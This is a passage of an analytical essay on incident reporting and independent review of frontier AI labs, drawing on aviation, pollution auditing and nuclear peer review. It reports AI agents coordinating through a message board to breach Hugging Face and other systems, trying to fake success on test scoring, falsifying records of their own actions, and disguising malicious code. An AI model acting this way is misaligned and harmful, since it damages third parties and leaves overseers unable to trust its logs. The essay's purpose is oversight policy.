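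Developers will never hear about some failures. Matias and Zhang point out that when anyone can download a model's weights, its developer has trouble seeing what goes wrong, so they want everyone in the supply chain to report incidents, including the firms that run the agents. They also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading the people who test them or investigate incidents.

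Outsiders can make up for part of this. Under the October practices, labs should set up a channel where affected third parties, such as a company like Hugging Face, can report incidents. Labs also have to notify the outsiders they affect. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health-statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox.

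### When one lab files most of the reports

United and TWA did not pool incident information in 1974. At a federal workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished reporting from information sharing, which people often confuse. Reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others, meant for learning. Market dominance mainly reduces the value of information sharing.

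If near-misses are proportional to use and all labs pool their reports, each lab will see the number of near-misses it had itself divided by its market share. A lab with 20% of the market would see five times as many as it would alone, and a lab with 90% would see only 1.11 times as many. The dominant lab would therefore take on a lot of paperwork for an 11% gain, while a lab with 2% would see 50 times as many near-misses, nearly all of them from the leader.

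A lab with a decisive lead in capability would learn little from other labs' incident reports, even if it had only 20% of the customers, because their models could not yet fail in the same ways. Its own reports would warn those labs about faults they might encounter in a year or two. But the leader has reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of how its agent got past a safeguard may also reveal how capable the agent is. A purely voluntary exchange would therefore be least reliable when the leader's reports would help other labs most.

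An outside body could give a dominant lab a second opinion on its own records. If the lab has 50 near-misses a year and its staff recognise only ten, an analyst who reads about all 50 and recognises half of those the staff missed would find another 20. But if the law requires the lab to report only "near-misses", the staff will send the ten they recognised, and the analyst will find none of the other 40.

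The reporting rule should therefore depend on facts a computer can record, not on staff's judgment of how dangerous an event was. It could require a lab to report every time an agent tried to delete live data without permission, contacted a forbidden address or used a credential that nobody had given it. The agent with the expired password would then appear in the reports even if every engineer at the lab believed the controls had held. Such a rule would flag many harmless events and miss kinds of failure that nobody had listed, so staff would still need a way to report anything odd.

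An outside body could also compare the lab's current incident rate with its past rate, which requires no figures from rivals. If an agent attempted 12 unauthorised deletions per million jobs in March and 12 again in September, after three announced fixes, the fixes probably did not solve the problem. Rivals' figures would help show whether 12 was a bad result or about the best anyone could do, but with a single leader there might be none to compare.

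Market dominance also makes reports harder to anonymize. NASA can hide an airline's identity by removing its name from a report about a confusing runway, because crews from dozens of airlines land there. If only one company has a model that can break into a bank's systems unaided, anyone reading about such a break-in can identify the company even if analysts remove its name. An employee who reports a colleague's decision may still be hard to pick out among thousands of staff, but is easy to identify if the report concerns a team of six.

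From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, leaving out trade secrets. If several labs file incidents, the office could describe a fault that three of them shared without naming any. If nearly all the incidents came from one lab, the office would have to publish either too little for outsiders to learn from or enough for them to identify the lab. The first edition may have little to cover, because Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold.

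## Independent and adversarial review

Reviewers can examine events that a lab never noticed and so could not report. How much they find depends largely on who chooses them and how much the lab lets them see.

### Assigned critics and real ones

The easiest way to review a plan is to ask a colleague to argue against it. In 1990 Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled the results of earlier laboratory experiments on this method. People who received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's advice made better decisions than people who received only the advice. An AI developer could spend an afternoon on such a critique before every release.

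However, a critic who sincerely disagrees seems to work better than one assigned to disagree. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her co-authors compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with the rest to groups in which a member was assigned to argue the same minority view. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and better ones, than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

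One explanation is that nobody has to persuade someone who is only playing the critic. The others can listen politely and leave feeling that they have dealt with the objections. For a lab with a long success streak, that could be worse than having no critic, because the meeting gives its staff another reason for confidence. An assigned critic also usually reports to the manager whose plan is under discussion, so the review is not fully adversarial.

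### Who pays the auditor

Outside reviewers have no such manager, but the company they review may be paying them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

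Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
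| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

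The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered, but Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. Repeating the readings would do little if plants could still choose an auditor known to be lenient, and a plant could offer a bribe worth more than the higher pay.

AI labs and their evaluators can have the same conflict of interest as the firms and auditors in the trial, so it is good evidence that the terms of a review affect its honesty. It is weaker evidence about whether reviewers will discover unexpected problems, because the auditors only had to measure a fixed list of pollutants. A second team could also check the auditors' work by measuring the same chimney ten days later and expecting a similar reading, whereas an AI model may behave differently each time. A public body could instead check AI reviewers by planting faults for them to find, as in the test proposed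 earlier for a lab's own testers. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal.

### Peer review at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every two years or so, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants spends about two weeks at each site. The team watches people work, compares it with the best practice elsewhere and gives the plant a rating. INPO does not publish the ratings, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

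INPO cannot close a plant, so its influence comes mostly from the other operators. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it told the owner's board that management had to change, and the two most senior executives soon left. The other operators had a strong interest in fixing the plant because an accident there could turn the public against all of them.

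American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules, and no comparable group of plants operated outside INPO. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO's peer reviews.

When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies. They could share embarrassing details because they were not competing for the same customers. But they needed other organisations running similar reactors, whose engineers would recognise bad habits. By the same reasoning, an AI lab with 90% of the customers could still have useful peers if other labs' models were about as capable as its own, while a lab with a decisive lead in capability could not, even if its market share were small.

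A sole operator can sometimes find peers abroad. Électricité de France runs all of France's nuclear power plants, and foreign engineers review them through a worldwide association of operators. For an American AI lab, the nearest foreign peers might be Chinese companies, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let them review the lab.

### Three outsiders at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the most detailed outside review at an AI lab, an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth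 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, records of what individual agents had thought and done, and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators tested whether these transcripts were enough by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

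OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and gave them almost everything from the agreed dates. With about 1,300 transcripts, they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" on the last visit. A review limited to the original two days would have got much of the story wrong.

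The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They searched for agents that had thought of warning a human and found at most six, none of which did.

OpenAI's technical report described the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, because many already believed that their tasks were impossible and were trying to make a false success look genuine. A lab that accepted the first explanation might hide its answer keys better and expect the problem to stop. If it accepted the second, it would also have to remove the impossible tasks or change what its training rewards.

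The two accounts also differ on whether the records can be trusted. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI meant attempts to edit a log afterwards, and the investigators never saw such an attempt succeed either. The falsified entries were small and obvious tests, but an early search for deception had missed them, and the investigators learned of them only on their third visit.

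Mowshowitz had found OpenAI's own report disappointing. His *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) treats METR and Redwood's findings as far more alarming. OpenAI deserves some credit for that contrast, because it gave them access while its own investigation was still under way and provided more data when they asked. Platformer noted that OpenAI was not obliged to publish so much detail.

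### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. It also agreed seven questions with the investigators in advance. The period included 27 June, when the on-call staff let the hacking test continue, but all seven questions concerned the models and the test. Nobody from outside examined why employees made the decisions they did, whether the company's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned repairs would work.

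The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could read what it had done but not test what it would do in a slightly different situation. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers' access to the model too. The company could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

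Time also limited the review. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and a million of them is roughly the length of eight novels. The reviewers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine change. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

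METR's reviewers also wrote that, while drafting and editing the report, they knew harsh treatment might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls. They stood by their conclusions. METR had turned down payment but could still lose the next invitation. Refusing fees solves only part of the problem that the Gujarat trial addressed, because OpenAI still chose its reviewers.

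Jackson and Ford objected that OpenAI had decided who investigated and what they saw, and would also decide what to do about the findings. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted AI investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. METR has asked for some of this itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

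### Tests by rivals and governments

Labs can also review one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, though OpenAI's o3 compared well with Claude.

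Each lab benefited from tests that its own staff had not designed. But neither gave the other access to its internal records, so an exercise like this could not have uncovered OpenAI's message board. The exercise also depended on goodwill between competitors. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of use, although it said access for safety testing would continue.

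A rival can also help a developer find safety failures without reviewing its work. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reports that OpenAI's breach prompted the search in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models.

Governments began setting up testing bodies in 2023, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company's staff and other testers had already examined the product, so this is a small but clear case of outsiders finding flaws that insiders had missed.

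A government institute can also compare labs without belonging to any of them. Wijk and colleagues cite a report by the British institute as evidence that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. Such evidence is useful to a lab tempted to treat its own case as a freak event.

### An uninvited intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic in less than 12 hours. The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that they reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and staff messages.

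AiSeek reports that Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also said that it closed the access the same day and that nobody had reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Like many companies, Anthropic has a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic decides which systems these researchers may attack and how, much as OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. A real attacker would ignore such limits, so an intruder who also ignores them may find what invited reviewers cannot. But during an intrusion, the company cannot distinguish a researcher from a thief, and its employees did not agree to let strangers read their job offers.

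An uninvited reviewer can also be biased. Musk's SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, and a young security company benefits from a famous target. Neither fact is evidence that Cathedral exaggerated, but a reader with only the two companies' statements cannot judge how serious the intrusion was.

British banking has a partial solution. Since 2014, the Bank of England has run a scheme in which approved security firms attack the live systems of large financial companies. Using live systems makes the tests realistic, and the attackers are accountable to regulators, who oversee the tests and see the results. A similar scheme for AI labs could cover the sandboxes in which they test their models as well as their office software.

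### What each kind of reviewer lacks

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to compel a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | Public models, and more by agreement | Owe the lab nothing, but gain if it looks bad | Very high | None, apart from publicity |
| Paid evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | Need the next contract | High, in small teams | None, unless a law or a customer requires their approval |
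| Government | By agreement, or whatever the law requires | No fees to lose, but open to political pressure | Uneven, because labs pay more | Potentially strong, if a law grants it |

METR's investigation does not exactly fit any of these rows. METR had the skill of a good paid evaluator and took no fee, but it depended on OpenAI for access and had no power over what happened next.

Paid evaluators also tend to become part of what they should be examining. Anthropic and an outside evaluator, Irregular, together ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies. UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* reports that a misunderstanding left internet access on when it should have been off. A different firm should determine how that mistake happened, even if Irregular is very good at testing models.

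Of the reviewers in the table, only government could order a lab to make changes. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models and restrict their sale. An institute that tests by agreement has no such power, and may soften its criticism to keep the agreement, as METR feared it might.

### When one lab dominates

A decisive lead would weaken review by rivals more than other kinds of review. Engineers at a lab two years behind could still spot a badly configured server, and Cathedral's case suggests that an outsider can get into a frontier lab's office systems without being as advanced as the lab. But those engineers would be less able to judge whether a new model was hiding something, because they would never have worked with a model as capable of hiding it.

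Reviewers would also lose independent tools if one lab's models were far better than everyone else's, because the only AI able to follow the transcripts might be the one being investigated. Wijk and colleagues had to use one OpenAI model to investigate others. In December 2026, a similar team could get a second reading from Claude or Gemini if OpenAI let a competitor's model see its records.

A lab's large market share would harm evaluators more, because a lab with most of the industry's revenue would probably also buy most of its evaluations. An evaluation firm with five equal clients loses 20% of its income if it offends one of them, but a firm that gets 80% of its income from a single lab would probably close if it offended that lab. The remedy from Gujarat would still work. A public body could charge the lab a fee, choose the evaluator at random and pay a second one to repeat some of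 the work. But this requires several competent firms, and a market with one big customer may not support several.

The supply of independent experts would shrink too. Suppose 1,000 people can review a frontier model properly, and five labs employ 150 of them each. Each lab then has 850 potential reviewers who do not work for it. If a dominant lab employs all 750, only 250 are left. Those 250 may also hope to work there. When there are five labs, a researcher who criticizes one can apply to the other four, but in an industry with a single large employer, a harsh review could hurt a young researcher's job prospects for the rest of their career.

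### The case for watching a single leader

A serious objection is that one lab is easier for a government to watch than five. A country with 60 qualified inspectors could send 12 to each of five labs, or all 60 to one. At a single lab, they could work on site permanently, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants, and would have time to learn how the lab's records are organised. METR's team needed three visits to establish what data existed. A lab with a decisive lead would also find it harder to argue that a month of inspection might let a rival overtake it.

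This is a good argument about access and perhaps about skill, but it is weaker on independence, because a government with one leading lab may come to see that lab's success as its own. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

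Boeing had a strong rival in Airbus throughout, so the case is not evidence that market dominance causes accidents. It suggests that a regulator that oversees a single national company may rely on that company's expertise and give it the benefit of the doubt. Foreign regulators grounded the plane first. They could do so because airlines flew it in their countries, but a foreign government would have no such power over a model that a lab uses only internally.

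Close supervision of a single leader would therefore need inspectors whose careers do not depend on the lab and who have a legal right to see its records and stop a test. A government could obtain those terms more easily while several labs are still close in capability, because each lab would know that its rivals face the same inspections, and a lab that refused would stand out. A lab that is already two years ahead has less reason to agree, and the government may by then depend on its models.
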